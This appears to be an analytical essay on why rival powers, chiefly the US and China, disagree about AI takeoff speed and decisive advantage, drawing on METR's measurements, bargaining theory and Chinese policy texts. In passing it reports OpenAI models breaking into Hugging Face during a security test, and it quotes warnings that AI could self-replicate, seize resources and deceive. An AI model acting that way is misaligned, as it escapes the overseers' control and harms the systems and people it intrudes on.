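# Rival AI Powers That Disagree About How Fast AI Will Take Off

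## Takeoff speed, decisive advantage and the case for doubting both

Governments, companies and scholars disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will shift power between states. Some expect AI systems to start improving themselves and give the leading country a lasting advantage within months or years. Others expect AI to spread through economies and armies over decades, as electricity did. The disagreement matters most between rivals, above all the United States and China. Each has to decide whether to race, ignore the other side, sabotage its projects or negotiate, and the two may have different ideas of what there is to win.

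The same facts about Claude, the AI system of the American company Anthropic, can fit both expectations. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do, published the results of eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. As KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that the use of AI in the company's own research explained much of the gain. Officials in one government could read this as evidence that AI has begun to build its successor, and conclude that whoever leads next year may lead for good. Another government's officials could decide that programmers have an excellent tool but people still run the research, and return to the question of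 how to get such tools into factories and hospitals.

The first government, the believer, expects a fast takeoff that gives the leader a decisive advantage. The second, the doubter, either thinks such a takeoff is unlikely or holds the diffusion view that AI's power will come from slow, wide adoption, with no single moment that decides the winner.

### What the terms mean

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do, to superintelligence, which far exceeds people in every strategically important field. This could take weeks, years or decades. Takeoff speed is separate from when AGI arrives. A government could expect AGI in 2040 followed by a takeoff of a few weeks, or AGI next year followed by a long plateau.

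Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do further research. Writers differ on how much automation qualifies. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute notes that the term often refers to full automation with no human intervention, and calls the growing delegation of research work to AI "AI R&D automation". The blogger Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that recursive self-improvement is already in its early-to-middle stages. Two officials could therefore agree on the facts about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there.

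A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the leader's aims. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Dan Wang, who writes on China's technology, describes two routes to such an advantage in a letter that the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* reproduces at length: cyber capabilities that cripple an adversary's command and control, or a scientific lead that no other state can close. A country can lead in a technology for decades without being able to dictate to others.

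### The argument for a fast takeoff

The believer's case is a chain, and each link needs its own support.

The argument starts with the claim that AI will automate AI research. Much of that research consists of writing and optimising software and designing and running model-training experiments, the kind of work current systems do best. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay of February 2026, bases its case for near-term automation on this. The evidence for partial automation is good. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that several leading laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code. The paper adds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

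The believer then claims that research gains compound, because better AI does more research, which yields better AI. Whether this cycle accelerates or fades depends on its strength, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses through elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a one per cent change in another. Net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop.

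In a simplified feedback loop between AI and research, each improvement in AI is smaller than the last if the product of the two elasticities is below one, and larger if it is above one. Suppose a 10 per cent improvement in AI raises research output by 5 per cent (an elasticity of 0.5), and this extra research improves AI by a further 4 per cent (an elasticity of 0.8). The product is 0.4, so the next rounds bring 1.6 per cent and then 0.64 per cent, and the gains add up to a little under 17 per cent. If the first elasticity is 1.5 instead, the product is 1.2, and the same 10 per cent leads to 12 per cent, then 14.4 per cent.

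The next claim is that a small lead becomes a large one. At the old pace of research, a laboratory three months behind the leader lacks three months of progress. If the leader starts making ten years of progress in one, the same delay leaves the follower two and a half years behind, measured at the old pace, and the gap keeps widening as long as the leader accelerates first. This assumes that the leader's discoveries don't reach other laboratories. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements that organisations share can make research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is. That kind of takeoff would be fast and would include many laboratories.

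The last claim is that a large technical lead becomes power over rivals. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, who rejects the claim, summarises it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* as the idea that whoever owns the superior model will be able to break into any bank, shut down any power grid and read any encrypted message. This is the least tested part of the argument, since nobody has had such a lead. It also depends on what the rival has in the meantime, including nuclear weapons, which a better model does not remove.

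### The diffusion view

In its strongest form, the diffusion view accepts that AI can transform whole societies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and use "normal" to describe how the change comes about. They separate the invention of a method, the innovation that turns it into a product, and the diffusion of the product through society, and argue that each proceeds at its own pace. In an example from Narayanan's slides of the same title, language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, and people making simple apps with it are the early adopters.

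Adoption is the last stage and the slowest. When a model passes a medical exam, it shows that the method works, but a hospital still needs a product, a regulator's approval, staff who know when to overrule it, and a rule for who pays when it errs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in high-stakes fields like this to lag decades behind technical ability, and they regard benchmark scores as poor predictors of economic effect. On this view, a laboratory could double its pace of invention and barely change the balance of power for years.

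In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies shift the balance between states as they spread across many industries, and that the state that adopts them most widely gains more than the one that dominates the newest sector. The United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy by spreading machine-based manufacturing, while Germany excelled in chemicals. Japan's strength in electronics did not carry it past the United States, where computers spread further through the economy. Ding emphasizes ordinary engineering skill, meaning how many people can adapt a new technology to an old industry. A state that followed his reasoning would fund technical colleges before it paid for a lead of a few months at the frontier.

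Other objections concern the compounding itself. AI speeds up research, but experiments still need chips, and researchers find the easiest ideas first. Graylin adds that intelligence cannot produce much new knowledge without access to the world, because someone has to run the experiments and physical experiments can't be rushed. This objection is stronger for biology or weapons engineering than for AI research, where most experiments run on computers.

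### Current measurements and their limits

METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence yet on the early steps in the believer's argument. METR compared the test scores of successive Claude models, including unreleased ones, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the finding that scores have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of the speed-up is about twofold, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI.

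Believers took this as confirmation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Linch argued that the twofold figure understates the effect: AI speeds up only the research work, and research has diminishing returns, a point doubters often cite, so a doubling of overall progress implies that the research work itself is running far more than twice as fast.

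Some of the reasons for doubt come from METR itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR measured against the growth rate of 2023 to 2025, which may have been unusually low, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he interprets the scores as a speed-up of about 1.4. The gain also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models.

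In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR reasonably treated those answers as very weak evidence. In its trials with open-source programmers, which METR (2026) revisited in February, developers using early-2025 tools took 19 per cent longer over their tasks. Later data suggest a time saving of 18 per cent for returning participants and 4 per cent for new ones, but both intervals include zero, and the people and tasks with most to gain may have dropped out of the experiment. Laboratories have long since replaced the tools tested, so the trials are now useful mainly as a reason to be wary of self-reported productivity gains.

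Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from the evidence, because most of it is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this material had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Anthropic's own judgement changed within months. In August it placed itself below the line it had drawn at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed its line.

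Even an undisputed twofold speed-up would not settle whether AI will take off, because a speed-up measures how fast progress is now, while a takeoff requires each gain to produce a larger one. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and it can start to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated in September that the feedback loops were still too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appeared to be strengthening. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view changed several times during the study. None of these figures show how soon armies and factories will use the results.

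### Accepting one step and refusing the next

The believer's case depends on a series of claims, and a power can reject any of them. It may accept that AI automates research but expect only faster progress of the familiar kind. Cunningham and colleagues allow that systems could become very good at AI research benchmarks without improving much at broader economic work, so progress would compound in the laboratory but little outside it. Wang accepts more of the case and doubts only the decisive advantage. He argues that Chinese laboratories trail American ones, but not by years. If they reach superintelligence soon after the United States does, he says, the United States will lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute replies that getting the bomb first did matter in the Second World War, though much less in the Cold War.

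Small differences at each step can produce a large difference in the conclusion. Suppose a doubter sees a 90 per cent chance that research is automated, a 60 per cent chance that gains then compound, a 50 per cent chance that compounding gains widen the lead, and a 50 per cent chance that a wider lead brings power over rivals. The doubter's probability for the whole chain is 13.5 per cent. A believer who answers 95, 85, 80 and 80 arrives at about 52 per cent. Both think each step is at least as likely as not if the previous ones hold, yet the believer would base a national budget on a conclusion that the doubter thinks improbable.

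New measurements may not resolve the disagreement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe contradictory worldviews that each seem almost self-evident to the people who hold them. They were puzzled when some readers adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, since their thesis had never depended on one release. An impressive release should not weaken it much either.

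### Three reactions to a believer

A power that doubts a fast takeoff or a decisive advantage can ignore a rival racing towards superintelligence, mobilise or attack, depending on which steps in the argument it accepts.

A power that doubts AI will give anyone a decisive advantage has little reason to react to a rival that believes it will. If followers catch up quickly, the rival is overspending, and the cheapest response is to let it. For example, Graylin estimates that the United States spends over a trillion dollars a year and China 50 to 80 billion, and that Chinese models are 2 or 3 per cent behind on benchmarks.

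Mobilisation means a sudden state programme that puts a technology the government had dismissed ahead of other priorities. A government can mobilise without being fully convinced. If it gives the whole chain one chance in seven, it may decide the risk of being wrong is too great, provided it thinks it can still catch up.

A doubting power would have to change its beliefs the most before launching a preventive attack, which is a strike now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The attack could take the form of sabotage against data centres or open force. A power that regards AI as a technology like electricity has no reason to risk a war over a rival's lead in it. The danger comes from a power that has come to accept every step of the argument from fast takeoff to decisive advantage and has given up hope of catching up. Such a power has good reason to hide its change of mind until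 it attacks.

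## How two rivals can disagree about the same technology

Two governments that disagree about AI may disagree about how fast takeoff will be, how decisive the leader's advantage will be, or whether the leader can control what it builds. People often treat these as one question because the usual argument for racing depends on all three of the beliefs that takeoff is fast, that the winner can dictate to everyone else, and that the winner can control its AI. A government can hold one of these beliefs without the others.

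### Speed, advantage and control

A government might expect superintelligence within five years and a takeoff lasting a few months, and still refuse to treat the race as a matter of survival. It could take this view if it has nuclear missiles on submarines and its admirals are confident that no rival will find all the boats at once. A rival's superintelligence would alarm this government, which might spend heavily on protecting the links between its leaders and the submarines, but it would not expect to be forced to surrender. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the general point that losing the race is much less frightening if AI does not provide a decisive strategic advantage. The government's judgment would be wrong if a superintelligence could track the submarines or break into the command system before anyone reacted.

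A slow takeoff can also produce a decisive advantage. A government might expect the transition to last fifteen years and still think that the leader's gains in industry and weapons would accumulate until nobody could catch up. That government has reason to compete hard, but it also has years to copy, bargain or form alliances.

Rivals can also disagree about control. A government could expect a fast takeoff and a decisive advantage and still conclude that nobody should build the AI, because the AI itself would hold the advantage. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) separates the capability gap between the leader and the follower from how bad each thinks losing control would be. Once a state's aversion to losing control passes a threshold, it prefers to pause, provided its rival pauses too. The threshold differs between leader and follower, so a responsible leader may want to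 pause while the follower, which sees a small window to overtake and worries less about control, races. In another case, both states acknowledge that a race will probably end in ruin but race anyway, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly predicts that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seems unacceptable.

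*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the three beliefs are not so easy to separate. It claims that superintelligence would be decisive only if its capabilities grew extremely rapidly, which is also when the risk of losing control is greatest. Anyone who races to build it because they think it would be decisive should therefore also expect to lose control of it. This is a good argument against someone who expects the advantage to appear within weeks, because that leaves little time for safety testing. It is weaker if the advantage builds up over fifteen years. An official who thinks engineers have mostly solved the control problem could also accept that a decisive advantage requires rapid growth and still race.

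### Private information and different priors

Two governments may disagree on any of these questions because one has information the other lacks. For example, a laboratory might show an American official test results from an unreleased model. If the official could share those results with a Chinese counterpart, the two should disagree less.

Alternatively, both may have seen the same evidence but started from different priors. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence. Suppose one government starts with a 50 per cent probability of a fast takeoff and its rival with 10 per cent. Both read the same study and agree that its result is three times as likely in a world heading for a fast takeoff as in one that is not. By the rules of probability, each should triple its odds. The first government moves from 1:1 to 3:1, which is 75 per cent, and the second from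 1:9 to 1:3, which is 25 per cent. Neither has made a mistake, but the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 50. A second independent result of the same strength takes them to 90 and 50 per cent, and a third to about 96 and 75. Enough shared evidence will bring them together, but they may not have time to collect it.

### Why an open disagreement should not last

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same priors, and the probabilities they now give to an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have different private information. Common knowledge is a strong condition because it requires that both know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

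Aumann illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and now puts the probability of heads on the next toss at two-thirds. The other gets tails and puts it at one-third. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw. Together they have seen one head and one tail, so both move to one-half.

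The exchange takes longer if neither knows how many tosses the other had. Three heads and a tail lead to the same two-thirds as a single head, so Ben cannot tell how much evidence Ann has, and he may reasonably give more weight to his own tosses. A government that hears its rival put the chance of a fast takeoff at two-thirds has the same problem, because the figure could rest on one impressive demonstration or on a year of internal data. Aumann's result implies that if Ann and Ben keep announcing their revised numbers, they will end up with the same one.

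The proof is short. If it is common knowledge that Ann's probability is two-thirds, then it is two-thirds in every situation the two of them still have to consider, however far they follow the chain of what each thinks the other might think. Her average over those situations is therefore two-thirds. Ben's probability must equal his average over the same situations, which is also two-thirds because he and Ann began with the same prior.

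Two people who reason perfectly can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In another of Aumann's examples, one person puts a probability at one-half and the other puts it at one-third. They can go on disagreeing because the person who says one-third isn't sure that the other knows this estimate.

If two rivals openly disagree for years, their disagreement must therefore have another source. They may doubt each other's sincerity, since announced probabilities become common knowledge only between people who trust each other. They may reason badly, or suspect each other of doing so. Aumann noticed that people who respect each other still disagree heartily about probabilities, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias. Or the rivals may have started from different priors. The economist John Harsanyi thought rational people could not, because anyone with exactly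 the same information should reach the same probability. Aumann considered his own theorem some evidence against Harsanyi, though not conclusive.

When governments disagree, the obvious doubt is whether they believe what they say. A minister who announces that superintelligence is near may believe it, or may want to secure a larger budget or make a rival nervous.

### Whether optimism causes wars

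Scholars of war face a similar problem, because wars often begin with both sides expecting to do well. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when both lose something by fighting. He imagines two states bargaining over $100, where either can pay $20 to go to war with an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

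Fearon gives three reasons leaders may reach such conflicting estimates. Emotion may bias them, the world may be so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions, or each side may have private information. He counts only the third as strictly rational, and even then both sides would gain by sharing what they know. He therefore attributes war to whatever stops them from sharing it, above all the incentive to bluff or conceal. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew how far its army had improved and had far better intelligence about Russia. It could not just announce this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

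A government with a secret, powerful model would have the same difficulty. Its rival may suspect a bluff if the government describes the model in general terms, but demonstrating the model shows the rival what to copy or attack.

The political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that optimism on both sides cannot by itself cause a war between rational opponents. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die, look only at their own, and decide whether to bet that theirs is higher. The bet goes ahead only if both agree, and each then pays a small fee. Alice might naively bet on a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob also bets only on 4 or more, a 4 can at best tie, so she should bet only on a 5 or 6. Bob reasons the same way, so a 5 is a bad bet too. The only bet left is between two sixes, which would tie and cost both players the fee, so neither bets. Between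 states, a rival's willingness to fight is also evidence of its strength, and if the two have a hot line, at least one will want to call and settle. The result holds under some kinds of poor reasoning, such as ignoring unpleasant news, but it can fail if the two sides start from different priors.

Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), reply that this model lets one side impose peace on an opponent that strictly prefers to fight. In the standard bargaining model, one state makes a final offer without knowing whether its rival is strong or weak. If a strong rival would win a war 80 per cent of the time and a weak one 40 per cent, then with Fearon's $100 prize and $20 cost, the strong rival accepts nothing below $60 and the weak one settles for $20. An offer of $60 guarantees peace and leaves the proposer $40. An offer of $20 leaves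 the proposer $80 if the rival is weak, but leads to a war worth $0 to the proposer if the rival is strong. The low offer is better whenever the proposer thinks the rival is more likely weak than strong, and war follows if the rival is strong. So in the bargaining model, war happens exactly when both sides are optimistic.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, reply that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war across the wider range of models in which either side can choose to fight. Their 2007 result offers little reassurance about AI rivals, because one government can decide alone to sabotage a data centre. Slantchev and Tarar's version is easier to picture in negotiations over AI. A leader who is sure that the rival is years behind offers poor terms, and the rival, whose best model is secret, refuses them.

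Agreement about the technology doesn't guarantee peace either. Fearon's other main cause of war is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain that it will later have the power to break. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* regards this as the larger danger in the period before one state develops superintelligence. Two believers who agree on the probabilities could still fight, because no promise made today would bind a state that later became too powerful to resist.

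### Where different priors come from

In *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), Alastair Smith and Allan Stam model war as a random walk of gains and losses, with bargaining along the way. The two nations start with different priors about who would win if the war were fought to a decisive end, as Smith and Stam explain in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (2006). In the model, later disputes are less likely to turn violent after a long war than after a short one.

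Smith and Stam's motivating case, which resembles that of AI, is one in which two countries watch a new weapon in somebody else's war and draw different lessons from it because they differ about how the world works. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that countries with a common prior can also draw different lessons. In their example, country A gives itself a one-half chance of beating country B, while B puts A's chance at one-third, because each has different background knowledge. Both then learn the same fact from the foreign war, which rules out one possibility. A becomes certain that it would win, while B raises its estimate of A's chance only to one-half. So if Washington and Beijing read the same study of AI progress and moved further apart, that would not prove that their priors differ, since each may be combining the study with information the other lacks.

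Fey and Ramsay's deeper objection is that saying rivals "have different priors" explains little. If education, culture and experience all count as information, it is hard to say what else a prior could consist of. The objection is fair when building theories, but it matters less in practice. An official who has spent thirty years watching factories adopt new machines slowly may hold a view based entirely on information, yet be unable to convey that information in a briefing.

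### What each side thinks the other expects

A state also acts on second-order beliefs, its beliefs about what its rival believes, and these can start a race that neither side's own view of AI would justify. Suppose two doubters would each prefer that nobody raced, but will race if the other does. Each scores the outcomes at 3 if nobody races, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only the rival races. Holding back is the better choice as long as the rival is more likely than not to hold back. But if each wrongly thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the other is a believer, and assumes that believers always race and doubters never do, then racing scores 1.3 on average and holding back 0.9, so both race.

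The mistake is hard to correct, because each government's response looks like proof of the other's fears. If each thinks a doubter would race one time in four, then seeing its rival race raises its estimate of the chance that the rival is a believer from 70 to about 90 per cent. Even before that, the signs are ambiguous, because a state that wants AI in its hospitals and factories buys many of the same chips and builds many of the same data centres as a state that wants superintelligence.

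Two doubters who are sure that no lead in AI can be decisive would avoid this danger, since each would let the other overspend. The danger arises when doubters still give the believer's argument some weight, or fear that the rival's programme would strengthen its army even without a takeoff.

A government may race even if it reads its rival correctly. Suppose it has learned that its rival doubts AI will take off fast, but thinks the rival still mistakes it for a believer in fast takeoff. It will expect the rival to race out of fear, and will race in response. To stop this, each side has to know that the other knows its views. Aumann notes that an event becomes common knowledge when two people are both present and see each other there. Espionage cannot create common knowledge, because a government that learns of its rival's doubts from an intercepted cable cannot tell the rival without giving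 away the source.

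## What the American and Chinese governments appear to expect

Governments do not publish how likely they think a fast takeoff is. Outsiders have to infer this from official documents, leaders' speeches, budgets and chip policy, all of which can be misleading.

### How to infer what a government believes

An action is evidence of a belief only if people who hold the belief are more likely to take it than people who don't. Most large governments now call AI a strategic technology, but a minister who expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, would sign that statement as readily as one who expects superintelligence in two years. The statement is therefore almost no evidence of how fast a government expects AI to advance.

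Decisions about chips can reveal more, because the best chips are scarce and a government that expected a takeoff soon would want as many as it could get. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he would license exports of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. But Beijing made Chinese companies apply for approval before buying the chip, according to Alvin Graylin in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Months later, remarks by the American commerce secretary suggested that China had still bought none.

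Suppose an analyst sees a 30 per cent chance that Beijing expects a takeoff within two or three years. If a government with that expectation would have a 10 per cent chance of rationing foreign chips, and a government without it a 40 per cent chance, then seeing Beijing ration them should lower the analyst's estimate to about 10 per cent. These likelihoods are guesses and apply only to a takeoff that is close. A government that expected a takeoff in ten years might keep foreign chips from its laboratories today so that domestic chipmakers have customers and can supply a much larger programme later.

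The American side of the trade is no easier to interpret. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, defended the licences by arguing that superintelligence was not imminent, so strict controls would cost American suppliers the world's largest chip market for little benefit. It also claimed that AI progress had plateaued, which METR's measurements have since made hard to defend. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Joe Biden, called the licensing decision "nuts". Trump may also have doubted that superintelligence was imminent, or he may just have wanted the sales.

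A government's budget shows how much it cares about AI but rarely why. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer, who held that China was racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. When the Believer cited the $47 billion third round of China's state semiconductor fund, the Skeptic answered that ordinary economic and military aims would justify the same spending. How a country concentrates its chips is a better clue to its motives than how much it spends. By one estimate China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but it spread them across small data centres, many of them underused. The Skeptic argued that anyone with money who was convinced that AGI was near would have pulled those chips together.

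The Skeptic compared the Bank of China's AI programme, about $28 billion a year, with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate. Because Stargate is a venture of OpenAI and its partners, its size is much stronger evidence of what investors expect than of what American officials expect.

Officials may also tailor public statements to their audience. A treasury secretary addressing party supporters has reason to make the rival sound frightening, and a security minister writing in a state magazine has reason to show that he follows the leader's line.

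### Two words that do not mean what they seem to

Translation can make a cautious Chinese document sound like a declaration of intent. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can mean AI with general human-level ability. It can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does several tasks instead of one, which would describe any chatbot. Chinese officials have a less ambiguous term for AI far beyond human ability, "super AI" (超级人工智能). *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, used it in January in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Watching Super AI"; Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation in which the commentator Peng Fei and the AI researcher Zeng Yi treated super AI as a separate subject from AGI.

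American documents now pose a similar problem in reverse. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Trump proposed "superintelligence" as a new name for AI because, as Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports, he thought "artificial" made the technology sound unreal. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he signed an order a week later that told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents and gave regulators 60 days to define the term. Since then, "super intelligence" in an American government paper may refer to ordinary software, such as a program that sorts tax returns. A Chinese analyst who translated the term literally could wrongly conclude that the federal government expects a takeoff.

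Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed superintelligence without defining it when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

### China's plans for AI

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set a goal of making the country the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. According to the Skeptic in ChinaTalk, its priorities at the time were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. A much-advertised AI "megaproject" spread about $300 million across dozens of small research projects.

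In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, the party's inner leadership, used the ambiguous term for AGI when it stressed the development of "AGI" and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. A couple of months later, an article in *People's Daily* explained the term as AI that handles many tasks, as opposed to specialised AI, and described it as being in its early stages. The party press usually publishes explanatory articles like this after a major announcement. The industry ministry then included "AGI" in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to build data centres with 1,024 processors by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of around 100,000.

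The Believer replied, fairly, that everyone in the field was discussing AGI in the human-level sense that spring, and the Politburo's advisers can hardly have missed it. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* of a transition from "weak" to "strong" AI. But ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case on government policy. The most persuasive part of that case is the industry ministry's funding round, since officials who had understood the Politburo to mean human-level AI would hardly have grouped AGI with the metaverse.

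In August 2025 China's State Council published the "AI+" plan, which comes close to a national programme for the diffusion view. The translator David Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and daily life. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The science section includes automated research and development, which could, at a stretch, be read as a hint of recursive self-improvement, but the plan lists it alongside elderly care and smart homes.

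The Chinese government has since confirmed this course in the outline of its Fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), which calls for deepening and extending AI+, as the scholar Yang Jianlei notes in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The Stronger AI Gets, the More We Need What?", 2026), published in the party theory journal *Red Flag Manuscripts*. Yang's argument is very close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. He calls AI a general-purpose technology and a new "production tool", and expects China's factories to improve it by giving it real problems to solve. He also thinks this path suits China because it relies less on computing power, where American chip controls hurt China most.

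Outsiders should be a little suspicious of that last point, because a government short of chips would want to believe that adoption matters more than the frontier, and would have reason to say so even if it didn't believe it. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, quotes an essay in which Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, makes the point about both countries. Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans tend to imagine a sudden explosion in software. China has a deep robotics industry and few top chips, and the United States has the opposite. Both visions may be sincere, but each favors the strengths its own side already has.

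### Chinese warnings about losing control

China's safety documents give a different impression from its AI+ plan. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, updates its AI Safety Governance Framework every year. In the 2025 edition, quoted in a *Wall Street Journal* report in Mint (2026), the regulator warned of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" that could let AI acquire resources on its own, replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. The 2026 edition, dated 14 September, describes AI as increasingly able to act on people's behalf, interact with the physical world and deceive.

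A regulator who writes this considers a fast takeoff at least possible, but may still think it improbable, since safety officials in many fields list disasters they don't expect. The passage gives no date, and it concerns what AI might do to humanity without suggesting that one country would end up dominant.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published a long essay on AI the day before the new framework appeared. In Cowhig's translation, he called AI the area of technology where countries now compete hardest and "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". He advised using China's ability to mobilise resources nationwide and, in the same passage, called for an application-oriented approach.

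The dangers Chen listed come from people who misuse AI. TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'* lists five: ideological manipulation, attacks on infrastructure, data leaks, a development gap and espionage. The development gap is the most useful of these for working out what Beijing thinks a lead in AI is worth. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), Chen feared that countries ahead in AI would invoke national security to restrict technology, monopolise industry standards and build closed systems. A country shut out in this way would be poorer and more dependent, but it could still refuse the leader's demands.

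According to Vanguardia's *El jefe de los servicios de inteligencia chinos advierte que la IA*, Chen wrote that whoever uses algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more accurately will take the initiative on the battlefield. This claim was ordinary too, since generals have said similar things about radar and satellites. A security minister might well leave a fear of total defeat out of a public magazine, so the essay is better evidence of what Beijing wants its officials to worry about than of the worst outcome it privately forecasts.

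The party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published stronger language on its website in July, after OpenAI's models had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), the commentator Zhong Yan (2026) wrote that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. Zhong blamed the incident partly on America's market-led approach and called for faster governance alongside continued development.

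Then, on 16 November, *Qiushi* published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) collected reactions to it in *Trump on superintelligence*. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others doubt that it carries much weight as policy. It may express only the journal's own view, and it does not call for a slowdown. The translation "intelligence explosion" is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, closer to a boom in AI than to a runaway process.

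The earlier texts support Sheehan, though the doubters are right that one article is not a policy. A regulator's framework had already raised the idea of a sudden leap the year before, and the journal's website had published a similar worry in July. The November article therefore looks more like an idea moving up to more senior outlets than one author's opinion. Given the Politburo's 2023 wording, one way to check is to see whether later articles in the party press repeat the claim about an intelligence explosion or reinterpret it as a boom in applications.

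### Whether China is racing to AGI

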